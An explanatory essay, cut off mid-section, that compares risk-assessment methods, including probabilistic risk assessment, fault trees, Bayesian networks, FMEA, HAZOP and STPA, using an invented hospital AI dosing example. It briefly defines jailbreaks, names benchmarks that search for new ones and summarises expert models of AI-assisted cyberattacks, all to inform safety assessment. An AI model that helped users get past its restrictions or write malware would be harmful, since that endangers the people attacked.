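# Finding unforeseen failures and quantifying known risks: how the methods compare

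## What is the difference between finding a hazard and measuring a risk?

Assessing a system's safety before anything goes wrong involves finding hazards and measuring risks, and a team can be good at one and poor at the other. Finding a hazard means thinking of, or stumbling on, a way that a reactor, a spacecraft or a piece of software could fail and cause harm. Measuring the risk means estimating how often that failure will happen and how bad it will be.

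A hazard is a state of a system that leads to harm under some conditions. Risk also includes how likely and how severe that harm is. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave the example of crossing an ocean. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is great in a rowboat and small on the liner Queen Elizabeth. They also counted awareness as a safeguard that reduces risk. A driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner is safer than one who doesn't, even though the hazard is the same.

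### Three questions

Kaplan and Garrick defined risk by three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? An answer to "what can happen?" is a scenario, a chain of events that leads from a first disturbance to harm. If sᵢ stands for a scenario, pᵢ for its probability and xᵢ for the damage it does, the risk is the whole set of such triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

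*The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) illustrates the triplet of scenario, likelihood and consequences with a fire or explosion that has a likelihood of 0.01%, costs $100,000, injures two people and embarrasses the company. The 1981 paper rejects the common formula "probability times consequence" because a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance can have the same product.

The subscript i in this notation ties each probability and each damage figure to a particular scenario, so analysts can't estimate how likely a scenario is until someone has described it. If they never think of a scenario, they leave it out of the total, which has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero. More data and better statistics will sharpen the estimates for scenarios already on the list, but they won't add new scenarios to it.

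Guidance on risk assessment also puts finding hazards before measuring risks. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, recommend that assessors first identify credible outcomes, usually with help from experts in the field, and include outcomes with no record of having occurred. Assessors then estimate severity and uncertainty. Shorter definitions of risk can obscure the first step. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, point out that the European Union's AI Act defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This definition leaves the scenario implicit.

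One objection, which Kaplan and Garrick raised themselves, is that any analysis is finite while the list of possible scenarios is infinite. Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 assessment of accidents at American nuclear plants, had made this complaint and said the real worry was whatever the analysts did not think of. Kaplan and Garrick agreed, and added a category, number N + 1, for every scenario not otherwise on the list. They proposed using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, to estimate how often such scenarios occur from the fact that none has occurred yet. But the category includes no description of these scenarios, so nobody can work out what damage to expect from them or design a safeguard against them.

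Sixteen years later Kaplan still described finding scenarios as "part science and a large part art". He had a theorem for probabilities but only working advice for finding scenarios. His first step was to write down exactly what happens when everything goes to plan, then look for points where events could depart from it.

### A hospital example

An invented case shows how that advice works and where it can fall short. A hospital installs an AI assistant that reads a patient's record and proposes a dose for each drug the doctor has prescribed. Under the plan, a pharmacist must approve or correct every proposal before a nurse gives the drug.

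The hospital's safety team looks for departures from the plan and lists one hazard, a wrong dose that the pharmacist misses. The team can estimate the probability of this hazard by splitting it into two events: the wrong dose and the pharmacist's failure to catch it.

P(wrong dose reaches the patient) = P(assistant proposes a wrong dose) × P(pharmacist misses it, given that it is wrong)

The team could measure both factors. It could have specialists recalculate a sample of the proposals, and it could add deliberate errors to the pharmacists' queue and count how many the pharmacists miss.

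The list omits a second hazard, which is that pharmacists stop checking carefully because the assistant is usually right. It leads to the same harm, an overdose or an underdose, but it has to be discovered separately because it concerns how the chance of a miss changes over time. Even an accurate figure from the assistant's first week is a poor guide to its sixth month. This hazard also makes the two factors dependent on each other. If the developers make the assistant more reliable, the first factor falls, but the second may rise because the pharmacists have even less reason to check carefully. A team that has not thought of this will treat the second factor as a constant.

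### Four states of knowledge

Sorting failures into "known" and "unknown" is too coarse. The easiest case is a known failure with a known rate. Pharmacists in the United States make dispensing errors in about 1.5% of prescriptions, according to *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* (Lester, Rowell and colleagues, 2025). The average community pharmacy filled roughly 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022, so that rate implies about 18 errors a week. Because this failure is already known, the open question is how to reduce it.

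People can find a hazard without being able to measure how likely it is. Anyone who releases a general-purpose language model that writes code can foresee that somebody will get around its restrictions and use it to write malware. Zanotti and colleagues see no clear way to attach a probability to that before the model is in wide use. They call this severe uncertainty, which means that people can name the outcome but lack a trustworthy probability for it.

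A failure can also be a new instance of a known kind. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developers trained it to refuse. Every developer knows that jailbreaks exist, but the wording that works next month may be one that nobody has seen. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 210 benchmarks, cites two, GPTFuzz and WildTeaming, that search for new instances of risks researchers already understand. Industrial accidents can be new in the same way. *Black Swans* (2017), the Norwegian Oil and Gas Association's guide to risk for the oil industry, gives the Deepwater Horizon disaster of 2010 as an example. A blowout is an obvious hazard for any drilling company, but the combination of failures was a surprise: the crew misjudged pressure tests and missed signs of fluid entering the well, the diverter could not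 divert the gas, and a cutting valve failed to seal the well.

The last case is a new kind of failure. According to the same guide, experts believed until about 1960 that natural gas could not explode in the open air. The experiments supporting this belief had used too little gas. Later trials with larger volumes showed that all hydrocarbon gases can explode in the open. A risk analyst in 1955 would have had no reason to list such an explosion or calculate its probability.

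Whether a failure is a new kind or a new instance of a known kind depends on how broadly the kinds are defined. If a kind is as broad as "the system causes harm", no failure is ever new. A more useful test is whether someone's existing description of failure would cover the event once it had happened. A reviewer who knows what malware looks like can recognise it whatever prompt produced it. The hospital's description of failure is "the approved dose is wrong", which does not cover a pharmacist who approves a correct dose without reading it, and in the records this looks the same as careful approval until the assistant makes a mistake.

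Risk analysts often classify risks using a two-by-two grid of awareness and understanding, the source of phrases such as "known unknowns". *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) uses this grid, as do Yu and colleagues. It is a little too coarse here, since Yu and colleagues place new jailbreaks in the same cell as emergent behaviours that nobody yet understands. But its "unknown knowns" cell raises the question of whose knowledge is at issue, which the four cases leave out.

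### Unforeseen by whom?

Kaplan and Garrick recalled that some people had put a rattlesnake in a Los Angeles man's mailbox. If someone had asked the man whether reaching inside was risky, he would have said of course not, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. Kaplan and Garrick concluded that risk is relative to the observer and depends on what the observer knows.

The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven, a main contributor to the oil industry's guide, turned this into a classification. *Implications of black swans to the foundations and practice of risk assessment* (Aven, 2015) divides surprises into those nobody could have predicted, those other people knew about, and those the analysts had considered but dismissed as too improbable. He separates them because they need different remedies. No scientist foresaw open-air gas explosions, and only better experiments could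 have revealed them. Analysts can learn what other people already know by asking the right ones, and can re-examine their reasons for dismissing a scenario.

The pharmacists' fading attention is one of the hazards that others knew about. Psychologists use the term automation-induced complacency when a person monitoring an automated system checks it less than they should, which harms performance. It is more likely when the system is highly reliable, according to the research that *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* summarises. In the focus groups behind *Designing Human-Centered AI to Prevent Medication Dispensing Errors*, pharmacists raised the worry themselves when researchers described an AI that would assess pills before the pharmacist approved them.

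The size of the effect in a real hospital is less certain. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Even very experienced readers dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%.

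Lester and colleagues found a much milder effect with 30 pharmacists who compared pictures of pills. Without AI, the pharmacists rejected 81.2% of wrongly filled bottles. When an AI that gave no indication of its confidence wrongly approved the bottle, they rejected 76.7%. The second figure comes from 15 people who each saw two such bottles and gave 23 correct answers out of 30, so one or two different answers would have closed the gap. The sessions lasted about an hour, and the researchers had lowered the AI's accuracy from over 98% to 79%, which gave the pharmacists good reason to stay alert. Neither experiment tested the hospital's situation, in which people work for months with a system that is nearly always right.

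Still, the team would have found the hazard by searching the literature or asking the hospital's own pharmacists. It counts as unforeseen because the term covers any hazard that the people responsible for a system have not identified, even if someone elsewhere has. This also shows a weakness in the "other" category. Kaplan and Garrick reasoned that an unlisted scenario cannot have occurred yet, since otherwise the analysts would have listed it. But complacency has occurred many times, and a team unaware of that would wrongly count years in which other people had accidents as trouble-free.

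### Four methods

Safety teams rely on several methods, and these answer different parts of the three questions.

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) lists scenarios, estimates the probability and severity of each, and combines them into an overall risk. It rose to prominence in the Apollo space programme and spread to nuclear power. Analysts there use the term "completeness uncertainty" for the uncertainty that comes from whatever the model leaves out, as Bensi, Mohammadi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Uncertainty in External Hazard Probabilistic Risk Assessment (PRA)*.

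Hazard analysis is a structured search for a system's hazards and their causes, and it does not have to assign probabilities. At the hospital, an analyst would go through every step from prescription to injection, including the steps that people carry out, and ask how each could contribute to harm.

In red teaming, people or programs deliberately try to make a system fail or cause harm. Kaplan recommended that risk analysts adopt the same attitude by asking how they could make something go wrong if they wanted to, a question he borrowed from a Russian school of inventive problem-solving.

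Adversarial testing uses inputs that a tester or a search program has selected because they are likely to cause failure. A tester at the hospital might change the weights and kidney readings in invented patient records until the assistant proposed a dangerous dose. The tester would have to define "dangerous dose" before starting the search. This test would need only the assistant, whereas a test for complacency would also need pharmacists and enough time for their habits to change.

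## How does a probabilistic risk assessment turn scenarios into a number?

A probabilistic risk assessment breaks each scenario into events simple enough to estimate, then combines the estimates using the rules of probability. For a nuclear plant, the result is usually a frequency, such as how many times a year an accident would damage the reactor's core. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees, the method's two main diagrams, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026).

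### Initiating events and event trees

Analysts first choose the initiating events, the disturbances that could start an accident. For a reactor, these include a broken coolant pipe and a loss of grid power. The hospital team chooses only one, a dangerous proposal from the assistant. If the assistant makes 100,000 proposals a year and 1 in 2,000 is dangerous, the initiating event happens 50 times a year.

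An event tree works forward from the initiating event and branches wherever a safeguard can succeed or fail. Suppose the pharmacist misses 1 in 50 of the dangerous proposals, and 1 in 10 of the missed ones harms the patient. (Some patients tolerate a single wrong dose, and nurses sometimes notice the symptoms in time.) Each path through the tree is a scenario, and multiplying the initiating event's frequency by the probabilities along the path gives the scenario's frequency.

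| Does the pharmacist catch it? | Is the patient harmed? | Times a year |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 49 |
| No | No | 0.9 |
| No | Yes | 0.1 |

The last row is the hospital's risk estimate:

100,000 × 1/2,000 × 1/50 × 1/10 = 0.1 harmful events a year

That is one every ten years on average. A larger assessment would have many trees, and analysts would add up the frequencies of all paths that end in harm. Leaving out a scenario lowers this total, though overcautious estimates elsewhere may offset the shortfall.

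A new hazard could enter at either of these steps. Someone might ask what happens if the assistant goes offline and pharmacists who are out of practice have to work out every dose themselves. The outage would be a second initiating event with its own tree. Someone might also point out that nurses trust the assistant too and have become slower to question a dose, which would change a branch of the existing tree.

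### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

The event tree treats the pharmacist's miss as a single step. To work out how it could happen, analysts draw a fault tree, which starts from the unwanted event and works backward to its causes. Gates in the tree show how the causes combine. An AND gate means all the causes below it must occur, and an OR gate means any one of them is enough.

Suppose the hospital team identifies two ways for a dangerous proposal to get past the pharmacist. The pharmacist may skip the calculation and also see nothing odd about the dose at a glance. Or the patient's record may contain the wrong weight, so that even a careful calculation confirms the wrong dose.

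miss = (skips the calculation AND sees nothing odd) OR (wrong weight in the record)

If the causes are independent, their probabilities combine like this:

AND gate: P = p₁ × p₂

OR gate: P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

Suppose pharmacists skip the calculation 3% of the time and a glance fails to reveal half of the dangerous doses. The AND gate gives 0.03 × 0.5 = 0.015. If the record has the wrong weight in 0.5% of these cases, the OR gate gives 1 − (0.985 × 0.995), which is about 0.02, or 1 in 50.

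The causes at the bottom of the tree are its basic events. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to produce the unwanted event, but would not be if any one of them were removed. The hospital's tree has two minimal cut sets. One contains the skipped calculation and the uninformative glance. The other contains only the wrong weight, so a single typing error can defeat the whole check.

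Listing cut sets can therefore reveal new scenarios made up of known parts. In a large plant, the list may show that two apparently separate safeguards depend on the same valve. The analysts knew about all three, but they hadn't seen that if the valve failed, both safeguards would fail too. However, a cut set can't contain a basic event that nobody drew, so the fault tree is the last diagram in which analysts can add a new cause by name.

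### Estimating basic events

For equipment, analysts estimate the probabilities of basic events mainly from operating records, by counting how often similar components failed. If a type of pump failed once in every 1,000 starts, that rate includes failures from every cause present in those years, whether or not anyone understood it. The estimate can therefore reflect unforeseen causes that are missing from the fault tree, provided that the future resembles the period of the records.

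Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate causes trouble more often, because it assumes that the failures are independent. If two backup pumps each fail once in 1,000 starts, and their failures are independent, both will fail once in a million starts. But if 5% of each pump's failures come from something that disables both, such as the same maintenance mistake, both will fail about 5 times in 100,000 starts, or about fifty times as often. Analysts call this common-cause failure and usually give it its own basic event.

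The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission covers this problem in NUREG-1855, *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs in Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (Drouin, Gilbertson and colleagues, 2017). According to this guidance, analysts have more than one accepted method for estimating common-cause failures, and the methods should give similar answers. The guidance also sets a floor for human error. Analysts should not dismiss a sequence involving several human errors because of a combined probability below 1 in 100,000 unless they have studied in detail how the errors depend on one another. The floor allows for links the analysts have not modelled, such as an operator's illness, which could cause all the errors.

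### Carrying uncertainty through to the result

The hospital team could get its 1 in 50 figure by hiding 100 deliberate errors among the proposals and finding that the pharmacists miss two. The estimate would be 2%, but a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%. With the other figures fixed, that range gives between 0.01 and 0.35 harmful events a year. If the team had planted 1,000 errors and the pharmacists had missed 20, the interval would shrink to between about 1.2% and 3.1%.

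When several inputs are uncertain, analysts usually run a Monte Carlo simulation. They use a probability distribution to describe what they believe about each input. A computer draws one value from each distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the final estimate is.

Each draw must use the same failure probability for all components of the same model, because what the analysts are unsure about is how reliable that model is. Suppose they think a model of pump fails either 0.1% or 1.9% of the time, with equal chances, so that the average is 1%. Squaring that average gives a 1 in 10,000 chance that two such pumps both fail. This is too low, because if the model is unreliable, both pumps are. Using the same drawn value for both gives an average of 1.81 in 10,000, since squaring gives the higher failure rate more weight.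 NUREG-1855 calls this dependence the state-of-knowledge correlation and asks plant operators to account for it or show that it is negligible.

### The same hospital six months later

If the pharmacists' trust grows after months of nearly perfect proposals, and they skip the calculation 39% of the time instead of 3%, the fault tree gives 0.39 × 0.5 = 0.195 for the first cut set. The wrong weights bring the total to about 1 in 5.

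100,000 × 1/2,000 × 1/5 × 1/10 = 1.0 harmful event a year

The risk is ten times the original estimate. The arithmetic was right both times, but the model wrongly treated the miss rate as a constant. The uncertainty analysis would not have helped, since a miss rate of 20% lies far outside the interval from 0.2% to 7%. That interval covers only how far the first week's test result could be from the true miss rate that week.

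The model can also get the direction of a change wrong. Suppose the developers halve the rate of dangerous proposals to 1 in 4,000, and the pharmacists respond by checking less carefully, so that they miss 1 in 5 of them. The original model predicts that harm will fall from 0.1 to 0.05 events a year, but harm rises to 0.5 events a year.

### Three kinds of uncertainty

NUREG-1855 distinguishes uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to ignorance. The PRA's probabilities already describe chance, such as which pump happens to fail on a given day. The guidance mainly addresses ignorance, which comes in three kinds.

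Parameter uncertainty is about input values, such as the failure rate of a valve. Model uncertainty arises when experts disagree about how to represent something and no approach is clearly better. For example, analysts have used different models of how a reactor's coolant pump seals behave when they lose cooling. Completeness uncertainty comes from what the assessment leaves out.

The hospital's mistake could fall under any of these headings, and the choice affects the remedy. A team that saw it as a parameter problem would plant more errors in the first week and get a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity. If someone had suggested that the miss rate might drift, the team would have had a model uncertainty, and could have rerun the calculation with a miss rate of 1 in 5 to see how much the drift mattered. Nobody did, so this team had a completeness problem. Nuclear analysts similarly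 assume that standby equipment has a constant failure rate. Drouin and colleagues describe that model as generally accepted but warn that the standard models may not suit every situation.

### What NUREG-1855 does about missing scenarios

The guidance splits completeness uncertainty into omissions that analysts know about and those they don't. Analysts may know, for example, that a plant's PRA doesn't model earthquakes or accidents during shutdown. PRAs also typically leave out ageing and organisational factors, because experts have not agreed on how to include them.

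When a known omission could affect a decision, the plant's operator can extend the PRA, narrow the proposal so that the omission no longer matters, or try to show that the missing item is too small to matter. The last option sometimes takes no calculation, as with avalanches at a plant in the middle of a desert. In other cases, analysts make a deliberately pessimistic estimate and compare it with a cutoff. For instance, they may drop an initiating event that happens less than once in 100 million years. The accident sequences they drop should each contribute less than 1% of the core damage frequency for the hazard in question, and less than 5% in total. The limit on the total prevents analysts from dropping a serious scenario by splitting it into parts that each fall below 1%.

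The most pessimistic of these estimates is a bounding analysis, which assumes the worst credible outcome. NUREG-1855 defines a credible outcome as one that relevant experts could believe and that has a sound technical basis. This is a reasonable working rule, but it makes the bound depend on current expert opinion. In 1955, for example, an open-air explosion of natural gas would not have counted as credible.

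A probabilistic risk assessment can't account for hazards that nobody has recognised. Because the failure modes are unknown, "they cannot be addressed analytically", with or without probabilities. The guidance leaves them to other parts of the regulator's decision process: defence in depth (several layers of protection, so that safety doesn't rest on any single one), safety margin (the gap between what equipment must withstand and what it can withstand), and monitoring how the plant performs after a change.

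Margin alone may not be enough, as the hospital example shows. The regulator's staff give the lightest review to proposals whose estimated risk is about ten or more times lower than the acceptance guideline. If the hospital's limit were one harmful event a year, its estimate of 0.1 would just qualify for that review, and the pharmacists' growing trust would use up the whole margin.

Monitoring would do better. The guidance describes how plants relax quality requirements for some equipment when nobody can predict the effect on reliability. The analysts assume that the equipment becomes less reliable by a chosen factor, show that the plant would still be safe, and then track performance to check that reliability falls no further than they assumed. The hospital could likewise assume a miss rate of 1 in 10, decide whether it could accept the resulting 0.5 harmful events a year, and insert deliberate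 errors every month to check the rate. These tests would detect the pharmacists' fading attention even if nobody had predicted it, because counting misses doesn't require knowing their cause. They would not detect a hazard that leaves the miss rate unchanged, such as an outage of the assistant.

### Indexing hazards by aspects of an AI system

An engineer can divide a power grid into generators, transformers and breakers, find out how often each fails, and combine the rates. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that modern AI systems don't divide up so neatly. Fine-tuning or a new release can also change how a system makes decisions, so old failure rates may not apply.

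Many developers measure capabilities instead, for example by testing whether a model can find security flaws. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability score is an input to a risk model, not its output. The score leaves out who would use the capability, against whom and with what result.

Wisakanto and colleagues try to fill the gap with a taxonomy, a structured list of the aspects of an AI system that could give rise to hazards. Its top level covers capabilities, domain knowledge, affordances (what the system's tools and access allow it to do) and the areas of life where harm could occur. For each aspect, assessors ask how harm could result from the system being good or bad at something. They trace the causes forward from the system to society and backward from the harm to the system.

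They then place each scenario in a band of likelihood and a band of severity. The bands span orders of magnitude, because the evidence rarely supports anything finer. For likelihood, the framework suggests this formula, as Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) report in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*:

P(harmful scenario) = P(capability exists) × P(misused, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse)

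Assessors come up with the scenarios by working through the taxonomy. This has an advantage over using a list of familiar worries, because the headings lead assessors to consider areas where nobody has reported a problem. An assessor at the hospital who asked how the assistant's competence could cause harm would have a fair chance of thinking of complacent pharmacists. But the formula fits that case badly, because nobody misuses the assistant.

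The assessment will miss a hazard if it falls under no heading, or if the assessors don't think of it when they consider the right heading. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that some risks will be missed, and recommend making ample allowance for them in the assessed risk. Murray and colleagues raise the opposite concern, that the framework produces so many scenarios that assessors may not know which to choose.

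### Selecting attack scenarios and asking experts

Murray and colleagues begin with a smaller set of scenarios and quantify each in more detail. Their method has six steps:

1. Choose representative scenarios.
2. Break each one into quantities that experts can estimate.
3. Estimate the risk without AI.
4. Choose evidence about what AI systems can do, usually benchmark scores.
5. Ask experts how that evidence should change each quantity.
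6. Combine the answers into a total.

For cyberattacks, the researchers first combine lists of attackers, targets and types of attack, which gives 560 possibilities. They discard implausible combinations, such as an amateur hacker attacking a well-guarded defence site, and favour those that have been common in the past, but also include a few novel ones.

For each scenario, assessors estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each attacker makes in a year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success. They divide the probability of success into steps, much as in a fault tree. Experts then answer questions such as "If this benchmark task were the hardest that an AI system could solve, how likely is it that a criminal group with access to that system could write the malware?" Each expert gives a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and a level of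 confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts discuss their answers together and then revise them.

The researchers convert each set of answers about a probability into a Beta distribution, a flexible curve over values between 0 and 1. For unbounded quantities such as money, they use a related curve with adjustable limits. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws random values from all the curves and calculates the total. It uses one expert's answers at a time so it doesn't combine one person's optimism about one step with another's pessimism about the next.

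The calculation includes the equivalent of an OR gate wherever an attacker has alternative routes. Analysts who use such gates in a probabilistic network normally add a "leak" term, p₀, for routes that are not in the model:

P(success) = 1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) …

Suppose two known routes each work 10% of the time. The attacker then succeeds 19% of the time, or 23% if we add a 5% leak, which is the chance of succeeding by a route not on the list. Murray and colleagues set the leak to zero for simplicity, which in effect assumes that the list is complete, though they acknowledge the leak's importance and don't claim to have included every route.

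Dividing a scenario into finer steps makes this problem worse. An expert who estimates whether a nation state could break into a network can use a general sense of how often such attacks succeed, which covers methods the expert couldn't name. When the researchers ask about specific methods instead, the estimate leaves out the others. Murray and colleagues therefore avoid splitting a step when the choice of sub-steps would add more error than it removes.

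They also tested one of their reviewers by secretly falsifying three of the twelve probabilities sent for checking, along with the reasons given for them. The reviewer objected to all three. A result from one reviewer is weak evidence, but it suggests that experts can spot a bad number when they are shown it. A similar test of coverage would be to delete a plausible route and check whether the reviewer notices.

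The method's output excludes any attack that the researchers discarded or that wasn't among the 560 combinations. Murray and colleagues give the example of an AI agent that attacks self-driving vehicles with AI-written worms. They judge that this bias towards familiar attacks may be acceptable for a forecast of the next twelve months, because novel scenarios, which they didn't model, are probably a small part of the risk.

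A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies the method to nine attack scenarios. It takes the steps of each attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of techniques that real attackers have used, which omits any technique that nobody has recorded. Nine human experts estimated the effect of AI in one scenario. Such a study can take experts up to a month of part-time work, so the researchers used language models to simulate experts and produce estimates at scale.

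In seven of the nine scenarios, the state-of-the-art AI systems of the time raised the estimated risk above the level without AI. The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The simulated experts were less uncertain than the humans and predicted a lower total risk. The researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. They published the numbers so that other experts could see where they disagree.

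### Representing causes in a Bayesian network

In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) want to determine when an AI-enabled threat, such as phishing, crosses a level of risk that should trigger a response from a developer or a regulator. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. Murray and colleagues also use such a network to combine their estimates, but Jackson and colleagues mainly study the causal structure, including the defences that might stop an attack.

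The hospital shows what a network can do that a simple multiplication can't. Add a node for the pharmacists' trust, which can be low or high with equal probability. If trust is low they miss 1 in 50 dangerous proposals, and if it is high they miss 1 in 5. Now suppose that a pharmacist misses a planted error. Bayes' theorem gives the new probability that trust is high:

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.02) = 0.91

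One missed error has raised the probability from 50% to 91%. This works only because someone included trust as a node in the diagram. New evidence can change the probabilities of existing nodes, but it can't add a node. The scenarios therefore come from the modellers' account of what causes what, and they can include only outcomes that the nodes can represent.

A standard Bayesian network also can't represent feedback directly, because its arrows can't form a loop. In the hospital, pharmacists who check less catch fewer errors, which makes the assistant look more reliable, which leads them to check even less. To represent this, the modellers would need separate copies of the nodes for each month. The network can also require too many probabilities. A yes-or-no node with ten yes-or-no causes needs one for each of the 1,024 combinations of causes, and few experts could supply them with any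 confidence.

### What a workshop of 22 experts concluded

Jackson, Murray and Wisakanto all co-wrote the workshop paper *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, so much of its criticism comes from people who built these methods. The paper draws on a meeting of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, and on its authors' later analysis.

Jackson and colleagues report that most current models assume their parameters are independent and that this is "rarely justified". An AI system that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it evade detection. If an attack has five steps that each succeed half the time, it has about a 3% chance of success when the steps are independent, but a 50% chance when one underlying ability decides all five. Touzet and colleagues also found that published attempts to quantify AI risk tend to overlook such dependencies.

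Correlations between parameters are difficult to model because the number of possible pairs grows so fast, from 10 with five parameters to 45 with ten. Each correlation is another number to estimate, and the uncertainty in that estimate may cancel out the benefit of including it. Some participants doubted that more complicated models were worthwhile when the data are so poor.

The workshop concluded that many current methods may in effect produce lower bounds on risk, because they model only a fraction of the possible scenarios. A lower bound can still help a company compare two safeguards or find the weakest point in an attack. It is much less useful for showing that a system is safe enough to release, which requires an upper bound. Nobody has an objective test for when a set of scenarios is large enough, even in cybersecurity, where the catalogues are relatively mature.

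Validation is harder still. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but the AI catastrophes that these models describe have not happened, and there are few records of near misses. The participants suggested partial checks, such as varying the inputs to see which ones change the answer. Modellers can also test single steps with controlled experiments, for example by measuring how much an AI system helps novice hackers, and compare the results with the experts' estimates. Another proposal was to record the assumptions behind each parameter and revisit them when new evidence arrives. At the hospital, such a record would have included the assumption that the miss rate stays at 1 in 50, and someone might then have questioned it.

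The workshop also favoured building several models of the same risk, because agreement between models with different assumptions should increase confidence. That is reasonable for errors the models don't share. But if every team takes its attack steps from the same catalogue, the models can agree closely and all omit the same attack.

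## How does hazard analysis search for hazards that are on no list?

Hazard analysis starts from a description of the system rather than from a catalogue of known attacks or accidents. Analysts divide the system into parts, steps or interactions and ask the same few simple questions about each one. They know the parts well, but they may never have considered a particular question about a particular part. Twenty steps and seven questions make 140 pairs, and only a few will match a worry that somebody already had. The analysts still have to think of the answers, but the procedure keeps them from skipping pairs that look dull or absurd.

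### Examining each part with FMEA

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts ask how each component could fail, why, and what would follow. In hospitals the components are usually steps in a patient's care. In *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, Anjalee, Rutter and Samaranayake (2021) asked thirteen pharmacists at a Sri Lankan teaching hospital to analyse how they dispensed medicines. The pharmacists formed two teams, and each team met five times for two hours. They mapped the process, split it into smaller steps and looked for possible failures in each step.

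Some of the failures the teams found were obvious, such as misreading a drug's name. Others came from steps that normally get little attention. One team noticed that a patient could pick up somebody else's packets from the dispensing table, and the other that a pharmacist could mix up the prescriptions of two children from the same family.

If the hospital with the AI assistant used FMEA, its team would have to ask how the assistant itself could fail. The team would probably find the outage that its first assessment left out, since going offline is an obvious way to fail. The pharmacists' fading attention is harder to find this way, because each FMEA entry concerns the failure of one part, and their attention fades when the assistant performs well.

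FMEA can also miss common failures. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) compared two English hospital teams' analyses of the use of two antibiotics with incident reports from the same hospitals. Of 22 relevant incidents over three years, 13 were of types the teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, which neither team had listed. Staff don't report every incident, so 13 out of 22 is not a reliable measure of coverage. The teams may have missed omitted doses because a process map shows what people do, and a team can ask how each action might go wrong without asking what happens if nobody does it.

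### Guide words in HAZOP

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) prompts a team to look for hazards it might otherwise miss. *Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) describes it as a structured form of team brainstorming that dates from the 1960s. The team states what should happen at each point in a process, then uses guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to find ways the process could depart from that. For a pipe in a chemical plant, any engineer would think of "no flow" or "less flow". "Reverse flow" is less obvious, and considering it might lead the team to notice that if a pump stopped, a reactor could push its contents back into the feed tank.

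In one step at the hospital, the assistant sends a proposed dose to the pharmacist. The guide word "no" gives the outage again. "More" could mean an overdose, or more proposals than a pharmacist can check in a shift. "Reverse" could mean that information flows from the pharmacist to the assistant, which might happen if the developers train the next version on past approvals. Every dose that a pharmacist approved without reading would then count as a correct answer. The team could easily have overlooked this hazard if it had skipped "reverse" on the grounds that proposals only go one way.

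HAZOP would also lead the team to pharmacists' fading attention if the team treated checking as something that can vary in amount, since "less checking" would then be one of the combinations. However, the hospital's plan says only that a pharmacist must approve or correct every proposal, so a pharmacist who approves everything without reading it is still following the plan as written.

### Losses, hazards and control in STPA

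System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) doesn't assume that something must break or depart from the plan for a hazard to arise. Leveson and Thomas (2018) give an example from car ferries in Washington State in their handbook on the method. A rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved while the engine was off. The ferries' motion triggered the devices in parked rental cars, and the ferry service stopped until enough tow trucks arrived, even though the devices had worked as designed. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) points out that an AI system may likewise operate exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to a hazard.

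The analysts begin with losses, the outcomes that stakeholders find unacceptable. Then they list hazards, which are states of the whole system that could lead to these losses. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards, none of which should mention an individual part. A team that wrote "brake failure" would probably overlook less obvious reasons why a vehicle might not stop.

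The hospital team might write down one loss, that treatment kills or injures a patient, and one hazard, that a patient receives a dose outside the range that is safe for them. The team describes the hazard without mentioning the assistant or the pharmacist. They then turn the hazard into a constraint that no patient may receive such a dose.

The second step is to draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system. Controllers can be people, organisations or machines. Arrows pointing down represent control actions, such as orders and approvals, and arrows pointing up represent feedback. Every controller has a way of making decisions and a process model, which is its internal representation of the thing it controls. For a person, the process model is a set of beliefs.

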